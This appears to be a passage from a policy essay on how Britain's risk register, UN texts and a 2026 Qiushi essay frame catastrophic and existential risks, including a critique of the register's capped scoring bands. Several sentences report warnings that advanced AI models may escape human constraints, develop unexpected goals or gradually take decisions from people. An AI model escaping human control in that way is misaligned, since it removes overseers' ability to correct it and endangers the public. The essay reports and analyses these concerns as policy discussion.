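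The scores also focus on harm within Britain. In the 2025 register, a limited nuclear war between two other countries scores 4 out of 5 for impact. The entry covers refugees, lost business and radiation monitoring, but not soot or failed harvests. In the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, the bombs alone kill 27 million people. According to a footnote, officials also have a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on Britain, which they keep out of the public register at a higher classification.

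AI and climate change mostly fall outside the scoring system that Britain uses for floods and pandemics, because the government treats them as "chronic" risks, meaning lasting problems that gradually wear down the economy, security or people's way of life. The government assesses these risks separately because it considers ordinary estimates of probability and impact less suitable for them. According to a government answer to Parliament on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the science and technology department also keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes scenarios of losing control that might kill nobody at first.

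### How the top category hides differences

The 2025 register gives the following bands. Deaths are only one of the measures that go into the impact score.

| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

The maximum for each band of deaths is five times the previous one, except that the last band has no maximum. A disaster that kills 2,000 people therefore gets the same score for deaths as one that kills everybody in the country.

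The pandemic in the 2026 register makes half of Britain's roughly 69 million people ill, or about 34.5 million. If 1% of those people died, there would be about 345,000 deaths, and if half died, about 17 million. The next table shows the published score for each outcome and the score it would get if the bands kept growing by a factor of five.

| Disaster | Deaths in Britain | Published score for deaths | Score on the extended scale |
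|---|---|---|---|
| A dam failure | 2,000 | 5 | 5 |
| A pandemic that kills 1% of those who fall ill | 345,000 | 5 | 8 |
| A pandemic that kills half of those who fall ill | 17 million | 5 | 11 |
| A disaster that kills everyone | 69 million | 5 | 11 |

The published scale can even reverse the order of two risks. Suppose the dam failure has a 3% chance of happening within five years, and the worse pandemic has a 0.1% chance. Both get the top score for deaths, but the dam failure scores 3 for likelihood and the pandemic only 1. The dam failure therefore looks more serious, even though its expected death toll is 60 and the pandemic's is 17,000.

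Extending the scale would fix this problem, but it wouldn't make extinction stand out. If the same bands were applied to deaths worldwide, the 14th would run from about 2 billion to 9.8 billion, so it would include both a catastrophe that killed four billion people and one that killed all eight billion. Parfit's two nuclear wars would get the same score, because the last 80 million deaths are a small addition on any scale based on multiples of deaths. Somebody who cares about humanity's future would need to ask, separately from the score, whether anyone survives and whether they can recover.

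A top category with no upper limit makes more sense if its main purpose is to trigger planning. The UK government (2025) has internal plans for each "catastrophic" risk, setting out what the Cabinet Office and the responsible department would each do. In 2026 officials raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5, after finding it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that it is now among the most severe risks, along with a pandemic. People can think both need a plan without believing that a water failure would be as bad as a pandemic.

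Britain also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties and power cuts, so that it can respond to disasters nobody foresaw. This approach is sensible, but it works best for disasters of moderate size. After a disaster that kills 2,000 people, hospitals elsewhere in the country can take in the injured and foreign suppliers can replace lost goods. After a global catastrophe, neither may be possible. Two disasters can therefore receive the same top score but need very different plans.

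### The language of the United Nations

In the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The Pact doesn't define either term, which probably helped governments agree on the text, because a country worried about rising seas and one worried about nuclear weapons can both call their danger existential. But nobody can use an undefined phrase to check whether a government has kept its promises.

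More recent UN statements about AI are similarly broad. Zhang Xiaoru's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (张, 2026), describes the latest findings of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, which warned that deploying AI quickly, on a large scale and without controls would carry huge risks for society, the economy and the environment. In July 2026, at the first UN dialogue on governing AI, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global mechanism to ensure that AI benefits humanity.

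The scientists conducting the UN's study of nuclear war, due in 2027, have a more definite task. They have to assess what the effects of nuclear war would be, but not whether it is an existential risk, so their work is useful to people on both sides of the dispute about extinction.

### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026, 青原 (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, "How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even endanger humanity's survival. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version on the journal's website, repeated the warning eleven days later.

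jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and that "intelligence explosion" could also mean something looser, like a burst of progress. The concern wasn't entirely new in China. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were warning about.

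The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay, in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay calls for constant human control of AI, firm safety limits, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It doesn't specify the limits or propose a budget or a slowdown in development. Because rival countries distrust each other, it recommends that they start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust, but it postpones cooperation on the danger the essay calls the most alarming.

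A few days later, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI, and the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. If the two governments turn this into a rule, it will cover who makes military decisions and will not require either government to estimate the risk of extinction.

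### Whether the existential label has changed anything

The American Act is the best evidence that existential language can affect what a government does. It led to an assessment that might not otherwise exist and will lead to another. But the Act pairs "existential" with "global catastrophic" throughout, so their effects can't be separated, and none of its duties depends on a danger being existential. In Britain, the label that leads to operational plans is "catastrophic". The UN and *Qiushi* texts have so far changed wording more clearly than budgets or duties.

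The label may still be useful. Official language can make a subject respectable before anyone spends money on it, and a civil servant who wants to study supervolcanoes will find it easier if the law already lists them. But these effects are slow and hard to trace, and governments may also use alarming words because doing so requires no spending.

Catastrophe is a better framing than existential risk for most government work. As with the AI laws, officials can check whether anyone has done what the rules require, and people who give no weight to future generations can support the work too. But officials who consider only present harm can stop at a threshold like 1,000 deaths and never ask what would happen if hospitals, trade and foreign help all failed together. Concern about existential risk forces them to ask, because it centers on losses that nobody can reverse.

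Governments could ask about recovery without using the word "existential", as in Boyd and Wilson's proposal that New Zealand add the loss of trade to its national risk assessment. Officials can check how many months of food and fuel a country has, and whether engineers could restart the power grid without imported parts. Adequate supplies and a working grid would help people live through the disaster and improve the chance that their descendants would still have an industrial civilisation. This approach works less well for a permanent dictatorship or a gradual loss of control over AI, where food and electricity might never run short. For those dangers, officials would have to ask whether people could still remove a government or take back decisions from machines.
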